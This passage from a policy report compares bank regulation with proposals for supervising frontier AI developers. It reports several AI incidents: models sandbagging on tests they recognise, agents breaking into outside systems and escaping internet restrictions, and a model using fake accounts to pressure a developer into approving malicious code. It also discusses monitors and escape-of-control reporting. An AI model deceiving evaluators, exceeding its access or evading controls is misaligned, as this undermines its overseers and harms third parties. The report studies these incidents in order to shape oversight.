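The lists take legal effect through national law. British banks must make extra checks on anyone established in a call-for-action country. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that new regulations ended the same automatic duty for grey-listed countries on 30 June, though banks must still make extra checks wherever they judge the risk to be high. Grey-listing now has less legal effect in one of the world's main financial centres.

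Listing seems to change what countries do. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries passed laws against financing terrorism sooner than others did, and argues that pressure from banks and investors was an important reason. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Listed countries often have other problems that put off investors, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of those problems from the effect of listing, but even a much smaller loss would concern a finance minister.

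The FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list in October 2026. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that it also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform. Iran and North Korea, which have much less access to international finance to lose, have stayed on the FATF's blacklist for years.

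Better laws don't necessarily reduce money laundering. For the book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. The experiment tested these firms rather than banks, but criminals can use anonymous companies to get past a bank's checks. The results also suggest that governments can satisfy pressure for new laws without enforcing them very well.

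### More capital and fewer weak banks

Banks have much more capital than they did before the reforms. In the Basel Committee's first survey under the new definitions, large international banks had common equity worth 5.7% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2009. The average was 13.9% in the Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*. The set of banks changed between the surveys, so the comparison is approximate. Equity is also a smaller share of total assets than of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's risk-weighted assets are half of its total assets, a ratio of 13.9% means equity of about 7% of total assets.

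The weakest large banks have improved, not just the average. All 116 banks in the Basel Committee's main group met the full Basel III standards at the end of 2024, according to Investment Executive's *Global banks bolster capital positions* (2025). The ECB (2026) put the common equity ratio of the largest euro-area banks at about 16% in early 2026.

An evaluation by the Basel Committee (2022) credited the reforms with an important part of the increase in banks' resilience. It also found that market-based measures of systemic risk had improved and found no considerable evidence that the reforms had hurt lending, though it acknowledged that they had made regulation more complex. However, the committee was judging its own standards, and governments and central banks had supported the economy heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic, the main shock of the period. The committee's *Evaluation of implemented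 Basel III standards* says this support makes the reforms' effects during the pandemic hard to isolate.

The evaluation came out on 14 December 2022. Within three months, banks were failing again.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology companies and lent to them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as venture capital poured into the industry. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, and it invested much of the money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value, and customers who needed cash began to withdraw their deposits.

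On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. By comparison, Washington Mutual had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. These figures come from the Federal Reserve's review of the collapse, in which the Fed is unusually frank about its own mistakes.

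Examiners had seen many of SVB's problems before it failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021, examiners told SVB that its management of liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) was below expectations, but they continued to rate its liquidity satisfactory. They found weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in three annual examinations in a row before they issued a formal finding. Starting in the second half of 2022, they spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

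The bank also failed its own stress tests repeatedly from July 2022, and managers then switched to less cautious assumptions. Supervisors still gave its capital the highest possible rating. American rules let a bank of its size leave unrealised losses on certain securities out of its capital, so the official figure did not fully reflect those losses.

The Fed's review partly blames Silicon Valley Bank's failure on looser rules for medium-sized banks after a 2018 law and on less assertive supervision. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* instead blames inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases. Higher rates did cause the bank's losses, but they affected every American bank and most survived, so they do not explain why supervisors let this bank stay so exposed.

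Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues in *Modernizing financial regulation* that examiners issued dozens of findings without acting on the risks that mattered. The record supports her on this. She wants fewer procedural findings and more objective measures in bank ratings. But one standard measure of deposit stability had made SVB look comparatively safe, because it ignored how many deposits were large and uninsured. An examiner with good judgement and the authority to act quickly might have helped more than a better measure.

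### Credit Suisse and the unused plan

Credit Suisse was a systemically important global bank. It reported a common equity ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, well above its requirement. But after years of scandals and losses, customers no longer trusted it and moved more than 100 billion Swiss francs elsewhere in one quarter. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over.

FSI's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements' training institute, lists Credit Suisse and three American regional banks among the failures and rescues of spring 2023. The four banks had combined assets of over $1 trillion. Swiss authorities had prepared a plan to wind up Credit Suisse and impose losses on its bondholders through a bail-in. They instead chose a merger backed by public guarantees, which they judged less risky, though they still wiped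 out about 16 billion francs of one type of bond. In the United States, the government protected even SVB's uninsured depositors.

The extra capital in other banks probably helped keep the turmoil from becoming a crisis like 2008. Wide public support also helped, though the reforms were supposed to make it less necessary. Capital rules do little to protect a bank that customers have stopped trusting. After the failures, the Basel Committee called on supervisors to get better at finding and dealing with "outlier" banks, as Jones (2023) reported for Reuters.

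### Risk outside the banks and looser rules within them

Stricter rules for banks also give other lenders an advantage. Banks' share of American mortgage originations fell from about 60% in 2008 to 35% in 2023, according to *Supervision and regulation* (Bowman, 2026). The economist Greg Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60% of non-bank mortgage lenders' growth up to 2015 to regulation and about 30% to technology. These lenders don't take deposits, so they can't suffer an ordinary bank run. But they borrow from banks, whose lending to non-bank financial firms has grown quickly, so some of the risk may return to banks less visibly.

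Bowman cites the shift as a reason to ease the rules on banks. Another response would be to extend supervision to the lenders that gained business. That would be harder politically but would not reduce anyone's capital.

American regulators have moved towards easing bank capital requirements. In 2023 they proposed final Basel III rules that would have raised requirements for affected banks by 16%. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. In March 2026 regulators published proposals that they expect to reduce overall bank capital modestly. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) adds that capital would still be substantially higher than before the 2008 crisis.

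One stricter part of the package would require banks with assets of $100 billion to $700 billion to include most unrealised losses of the kind that SVB left out, phased in over five years. Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026) reports an official estimate that the main proposal for such banks would still cut their overall requirements by 3%. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to approve final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

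The EU and Britain have also postponed parts of the final standards, to 2027 and 2028, and Canada has put off its remaining changes indefinitely because of uncertainty over American tariffs, according to the encyclopedia article *Basel III*. European and British officials cited doubts about what the United States would do. Governments had adopted the standards partly because their competitors were doing the same, so they had a reason to wait when the United States, the largest financial market, hesitated.

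## Which tools of financial regulation could apply to AI developers, and where do they stop working?

Financial regulators discuss AI for two separate reasons. One is that banks use AI and criminals can use it against banks, so supervisors need rules for AI inside the financial system. The other is the idea of supervising the companies that build AI roughly as governments supervise banks. The two are easy to confuse because the same officials talk about both.

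In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026, Andrew Bailey described cyber risk as the most immediate concern (FSB, 2026). Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). According to the FSB's summary, frontier models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks and undermine confidence across the whole system. Bailey wanted financial firms, and the technology suppliers they share, to be able to recover from an attack. He also asked governments to support the safe release of models, a request that concerns AI developers only because their products could harm banks.

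In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for dealing with AI and climate change. In the interview with the Financial Times (2024), he praised the "really remarkable" cooperation that had kept the financial system stable through a pandemic and two wars. But Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse had failed only ten months earlier, which showed some flaws in the regulation he was recommending. His speech that April, *Managing AI in banking* (2024), instead discussed how banks themselves use AI.

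Luke Budka, an AI director at a marketing agency, told Verdict that the blueprint could not work because hundreds of thousands of language models were already running on personal computers. This is a good argument against supervising everyone who uses AI, but a much weaker one against supervising the few companies that train the largest models.

### Examiners inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for improving AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His plan called for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and he cited the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic began this arrangement with METR, a non-profit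 that evaluates frontier models.

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's work with less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They saw the internal version of the August report, including examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, but had no other evidence to check it against.

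Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from its models as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

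METR could only publish its opinion, whereas a bank supervisor who reached the same view could order the bank to improve. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

The closer arrangement started in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have challenged the company on such a specific point without seeing its data.

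Readers can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

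American bank supervisors also keep some findings secret, including the grades they give individual banks. The public relies on these supervisors because they work for an authority with legal powers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has no powers that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of these employees.

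Gyges is right about authority, but even a weak examiner can be useful, because preparing for an examination can reveal problems that a company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and in July 2026 it disclosed three. In August, while assembling records for an outside examination by METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

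But Anthropic chose to cooperate, and a company with more to hide could refuse. A law could give examiners a right of entry and stop companies from dismissing them. Making sure examiners acted on what they found would be harder, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had legal powers and still moved too slowly.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The closest counterpart to a stress test is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Testers try to get a model to do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, to find out whether it can. Both tests are meant to find a problem before it causes damage.

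In a stress test, the supervisor applies hypothetical losses to a bank's real balance sheet. Managers may rearrange the bank's holdings beforehand, but a mortgage does not behave differently during a test, whereas an AI model might. Researchers have shown that frontier models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its case the possibility that models notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

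During testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether those models had improved or had realised they were being tested. If organisations with this much access can't agree, a regulator should be wary of treating a good score as proof of safety.

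The incident also shows that testing a model can itself do harm, whereas a stress test cannot cause the recession in its scenario. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

Financial supervisors can make a stress test harsher by assuming higher unemployment, but AI testers have to invent harder tasks and can run out of ideas for them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to reveal much.

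Bank examiners read loan files as well as stress test results. For AI, the equivalent would be records of how models behave in everyday use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Evaluations are also better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails to break into a network during a test may be holding back. A regulator could therefore tighten restrictions whenever a model showed a dangerous capability, but require evidence beyond test results before loosening them.

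### Checking who rents the chips

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and cloud companies could do the same for anyone who rents a large amount of computing power. Ansari describes checks on a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. Providers could also count each customer's chip-hours and give a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. They would not need to see the customer's data or code.

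Customers could avoid the warning by dividing their work among several providers. On the assumptions used earlier for inspections, one H100 chip performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Suppose each provider must report any customer who reaches half of that, or about 35 million. A customer who splits the run equally among three providers uses only about 23 million at each, so none of them has to report it.

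Splitting a run like this is awkward, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data during training. Regulators could also ask providers to report to one register, which would add up each customer's use. To hide the total, the customer would then need several false identities or a provider in a country outside the scheme. The shell-company experiment described earlier suggests that false identities would not be hard to get.

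Cloud providers cannot check developers that use their own chips, as Google does when it trains models in its own data centres. Customer checks would therefore do little to restrain the largest developers, whose identities are already known. The checks are better suited to finding smaller or secretive developers that have to rent chips.

### Planning for a shutdown

Large banks must plan for their own failure. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests that AI developers write similar plans for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Writing these plans would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. For instance, a developer might discover that its own security monitoring ran on the model it was planning to switch off.

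A bank's resolution plan is meant to keep services running while its owners lose their money, but an AI developer's shutdown plan has to stop the service itself. If hospitals and power companies depended on a model, a government might hesitate to use the plan, as the Swiss authorities hesitated to use the one for Credit Suisse. Developers could make the decision easier by keeping an older, safer model ready to take over, but they could not recall weights that somebody had already stolen or published.

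Voluntary plans are also easy to change. Mehta notes that an early version of Anthropic's safety policy contained commitments to pause or halt, and that a 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Bank rules would fit AI developers best in bankruptcy. A failed developer's model weights might be its most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. An ordinary bankruptcy court has little reason to ask how securely the buyer would keep them. A special authority, like the ones that wind up failed banks, could take custody of the weights and require its approval for any sale.

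### Extra duties for the largest developers

Mehta would also create a category of "Systemically Important AI Institution", modelled on the one for systemically important banks. It would cover laboratories whose capabilities, share of computing power or links to other businesses would make their failure or compromise serious for everyone else. These laboratories would face the strictest requirements, while small projects would have little paperwork.

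Size can be a poor guide to risk. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* points out that Silicon Valley Bank was too small for the strictest American rules, yet its collapse threatened the wider financial system. A small company that adapts a model to control critical infrastructure could likewise pose more risk than its revenue suggests.

The capital surcharge on systemically important banks gives them a reason to become smaller and simpler, which reduces the danger they pose. An AI developer could escape designation by making its models less capable, but it has little incentive to because it sells capability. Supervisors worry most about a bank when it is failing, whereas an AGI developer may be most dangerous when its research is going well. A designation for AI should therefore depend heavily on what a company's internal models can do, even if the company has few customers.

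### A two-layer warning system

These tools mostly deal with one developer at a time. Mehta's paper, presented in July 2026 at a machine learning conference in Seoul, is about risks that build up across several developers. A "jailbreak", a way around one model's safeguards, may also work on other developers' similar models before any company has finished its own review. The paper's proposal covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the public ones and subject to fewer rules.

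The first layer is a reporting system:

1. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors.
2. A government coordinator ranks each report by how much damage the model could do, whether a breach is confirmed, and whether other developers have similar problems. In the American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports, and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would assess them.
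3. The coordinator sends the report to one of four expert groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models.
4. The group follows a plan agreed in advance. It might isolate the model from the network, withdraw people's access to it or require changes to how the company uses it. The most severe cases go to the National Security Council.

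The second layer sets safety requirements in advance, much as a bank's risk-weighted assets determine how much capital it needs. A developer with a riskier model would have to do more testing, submit to more independent audits and deploy the model more slowly. Mehta proposes three measures.

*Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by a score for autonomy and another for reach, both between 0 and 1. A model with an effective training compute of 10^26 operations, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach score of 0.5 would get 4 × 10^25. If the company then connected the model to many more of its systems and the reach score rose to 1, the result would double.

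*Cumulative red-team hours* are the total hours experts have spent attacking the model, with less weight given to hours from testers who have little independence or access. The access weights below are Mehta's illustrations, and we made up the independence weights.

| Testers | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff with the model's weights | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 300 |
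| Outsiders using only the public interface | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Outsiders with the model's weights | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

The *alignment robustness score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and during long tasks.

Recent values of these measures set the basic requirements. Controls tighten at once if a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold that its developer declared beforehand. The coordinator also watches the whole industry and would respond if, for example, the same kind of jailbreak worked at two companies within one reporting period. A "capability surge index", based mainly on how fast compute-at-risk is growing across the largest developers, would oblige the coordinator to decide publicly whether to tighten everyone's requirements, though the coordinator would keep the final say.

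One weakness of the index is that Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system yet seen. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous in the same year, the standard would rise with them and their scores would stay the same. The index is meant to detect a shared build-up, but it would miss this one unless compute also grew or the benchmark results that feed into the index showed the increase. An absolute scale would be better, although somebody would have to keep extending it.

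There is no experimental evidence that the system would work, and the Commerce Department bodies currently have no power to require these reports. Mehta proposes to test the system in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model, that measure how quickly people respond. Mehta also admits that the measures would be "estimates layered on estimates" and could create false confidence, and wants pilot exercises to calibrate or disprove them. Such estimates are reasonable for a pilot but a poor basis for telling a developer that its model is safe.

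Developers would also have an incentive to game the measures, as banks do when they choose assumptions that make their loans look less risky. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so banks cannot use their own models to cut their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables for AI and would require companies to publish both their own figure and the standard one.

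The reporting layer is the more promising half because it would be useful even if nobody could agree on the scores. Part of it already exists in voluntary form. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. An examiner who sees all four companies can notice a shared weakness that each company might dismiss as a small problem of its own.

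### Harm that money cannot repair

A bank's capital can absorb its losses because those losses are in money. An AI developer's equity could likewise compensate a business for a cyberattack that the developer's model made possible, but it could not bring back people who died in an engineered pandemic or restore control over a system that had escaped.

Liability insurance could do part of capital's job. If developers had to carry it, insurers with their own money at stake would inspect safety practices, charge careless companies more and refuse to cover the worst. Their premiums would also supply something that Mehta thinks AI lacks, a price that tells the market how risky each developer is. But insurance gives weak incentives where the possible harm exceeds what anyone can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage:

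- Expected damage: $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million a year
- Expected payment, if the developer and its insurers can pay at most $50 billion: $50 billion ÷ 10,000 = $5 million a year

The developer and its insurers would have a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk justifies. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, a court could add punitive damages for the much larger disaster it had risked. Developers would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened. This remedy depends on smaller harms coming first and on courts sensibly estimating the risk of a disaster that has not happened.

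Operators of American nuclear plants must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but the law limits their total liability, so the public bears the rest of the risk. An insurance requirement for AI developers would probably end up with a similar limit. It could still improve their behaviour where the damage is large but can still be compensated, as with most cyberattacks. For irreversible harm, governments would need rules that stop the dangerous activity.

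Finance also has a lender of last resort. When frightened customers withdraw their money from a sound bank, the central bank can lend it cash until the panic passes. Mehta points out that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned system that has spread beyond its developer. Governments could stockpile medical supplies or prepare emergency teams to repair software, but these would help only with harms that unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Mehta concludes that much more depends on precautions taken in advance, which is a reason for stricter requirements than banks face.

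### No history of AGI failures

Bank regulators can study hundreds of failures when they decide how much capital a bank needs. INSEAD Knowledge warns that copying finance's risk models for AI could miss important dangers, because nobody has data on past AI crises. An insurer would have the same difficulty setting a premium.

Data on near misses can fill some of the gap. For example, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts gives some idea of how often its models had broken into outside systems. Such records help in managing today's models, but a more capable system could fail in ways that no current model can.

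Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to rely heavily on auditing. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this risk are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, would rather have outside teams gather evidence as scientists do and publish as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evidence, and developers could learn from each other's methods.

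This objection is stronger against certificates than against resident examiners, since an investigator needs the same access as an auditor. For the next few years, examiners might do more good by investigating what happens inside companies than by passing or failing them.

Financial rules also tend to arrive after a crisis, and the first AGI crisis might be one that nobody could recover from. Smaller incidents have already prompted some action. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training in 2026 after a wave of misalignment incidents, but they did so voluntarily and could speed up again. Mehta hopes that a voluntary reporting scheme would at least give legislators tested rules to adopt when they were ready to act.

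### Who pays and appoints the examiners

An AI developer that picks its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a bond issuer that picks its own credit rating agency, because an evaluator that is too critical may not be invited back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. This removes one conflict of interest, but the company still decides which evaluators to admit.

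*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) tested a better arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

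AI regulators could copy the first two parts quite easily by charging developers a levy and assigning evaluators themselves. The repeat measurements would be harder. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is safe, as Anthropic and the AI Security Institute did about the newer Claude models. Regulators would also have few qualified evaluators to assign at random.

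The shortage of experts is worse for governments. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the knowledge gap between regulators and companies is wider in AI than in finance and will probably grow. The AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable team, although its staff could presumably earn much more at the companies they test. Regulators could pay above normal government rates, as some financial regulators already do.

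Officials who expect to work for a developer later may also regulate it too leniently. Mehta proposes a waiting period before they can take such jobs, and public disclosure of their private meetings with companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries about influence earlier, when companies propose the rules. He notes that Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A rule that suits the leading company may still be good, but that company's rivals and the public have reason to want someone else to write it.

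Mehta also considers the opposite danger, that a government abuses its access. Officials could use safety reports to learn about companies' capabilities, demand secret backdoors or punish a developer that has fallen out of political favour. He would limit by law how officials use the reports, keep model weights and user data out of them, let companies challenge decisions in court, and make the system expire unless legislators renew it.

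## How long did the three regimes take to build, and would that be fast enough for AGI?

All three regimes took years to build. These are the main dates, with the two big international standards on bank capital listed separately:

| | First warning or failure | Triggering event | Agreement | In force | First major repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Discovery of fission, 1938 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | NPT, 1968 | 1970 | Additional Protocol, 1997 |
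| Ozone | CFC hypothesis, 1974 | Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1989 | London changes, 1990 |
| Bank capital, first standard | Failures of Herstatt and Franklin National, 1974 | Latin American debt crisis, 1982 | Basel I, 1988 | End of 1992 | Rules on trading losses, 1996 |
| Bank capital, after the 2008 crisis | Run on Northern Rock, 2007 | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Basel III, 2010 | From 2013, in stages | Final package, 2017, still not fully in force |

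The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. If we count from Hiroshima instead of the discovery of fission, the nuclear delay falls from 30 years to 23. Either way, the delay did lasting harm. Ireland proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, when three states had tested one. France and China had also done so by 1968, so the NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states. A late agreement on AGI would probably also have to accept whoever had already built it.

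### The role of disasters

The IAEA was founded more than a decade after Hiroshima, even though proposals for nuclear regulation came quickly. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) recounts that the physicist Alvin Weinberg called for regulation before a US Senate committee only four months after the bombing. Governments acted faster after a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within ten months, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and signed the partial test ban. The crisis had frightened both governments, and they had already been negotiating a test ban for years.

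International banking regulation came only after banks had lost money. The German bank Herstatt closed in June 1974, after other banks had paid it Deutschmarks but before they had received their dollars in return. Central banks set up the Basel Committee within months, but its first agreement only divided up responsibility for supervising international banks. A common capital standard came 14 years after Herstatt, once the Latin American debt crisis had threatened some of the largest American banks. The committee published Basel III only 27 months after Lehman Brothers failed. It moved faster partly because the 2008 crisis was much worse, but also because it already had members, staff and an earlier standard to revise.

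Montreal is the most useful case for AGI because governments agreed before the damage to people's health was large and before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected air currents or the solar cycle. American research aircraft were flying through the hole in September 1987 as diplomats finished the protocol, and the first results, which pointed strongly to chlorine, came out two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the talks relied on models of gradual global ozone loss and left Antarctica aside. Public alarm about the hole probably still helped.

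So governments can act without a disaster to prompt them. But the ozone negotiators had a specific chemical mechanism, 13 years of research on it and models that estimated how much ozone each level of CFC use would destroy. Nobody has a comparable model of how much risk a larger AI training run adds.

### AI's pace

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Thirteen years passed between the CFC hypothesis and the Montreal Protocol. At 2.5-fold a year, that would be:

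2.5^13 ≈ 150,000-fold growth

This illustrates the mismatch and is not a forecast. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of today's largest, would need over forty times as much electricity as the world now generates if it were made 150,000 times bigger with the same chips. Growth will have to slow, or chips will have to become far more efficient, long before then.

The shorter delays are a better guide. British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, 28 months before the Montreal Protocol was signed. At the current rate, quarterly additions of computing capacity would grow about 8-fold in that time. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster, by about 5-fold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would grow over 40-fold in 28 months. If negotiators began by proposing a limit equal to the largest training run at the time, the largest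 run could be 40 times the limit by the time they finished.

Some people building AGI expect it very soon. In October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower standard than Hassabis's, at over 50% before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If governments started serious talks now and took 28 months, they would finish in April 2029, after Legg's date and in the middle of Hassabis's range. The Montreal Protocol took another 15 months to come into force. With the same delay, an AGI agreement would come into force in mid-2030.

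Both men helped found a company that is trying to build AGI, and confident forecasts about dangerous technology have been wrong before, as McNamara's was about the second wave of nuclear states. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, governments will have time to regulate many uses of AI as they appear. That time would help less with dangers inside a developer's laboratory, which don't depend on anyone else adopting the system.

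### The incidents of 2026 as warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these abilities case by case. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

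For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It extended its automated monitoring to training runs and evaluations it had not covered before, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

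These measures did not prevent another escape about a month later, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company then ended all internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

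The warnings therefore changed one company's practices within weeks. Congress responded quickly too, but with proposals:

- In July, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described.
- Another House bill, covered by Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, would set security standards for AI agents.
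- Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. At a hearing the next day, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. A legal advocacy group had just sued OpenAI in California to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after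 Republican objection*.

Washington did produce a voluntary accord, which President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the resulting reports. The signatories left open whether these steps might later become law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

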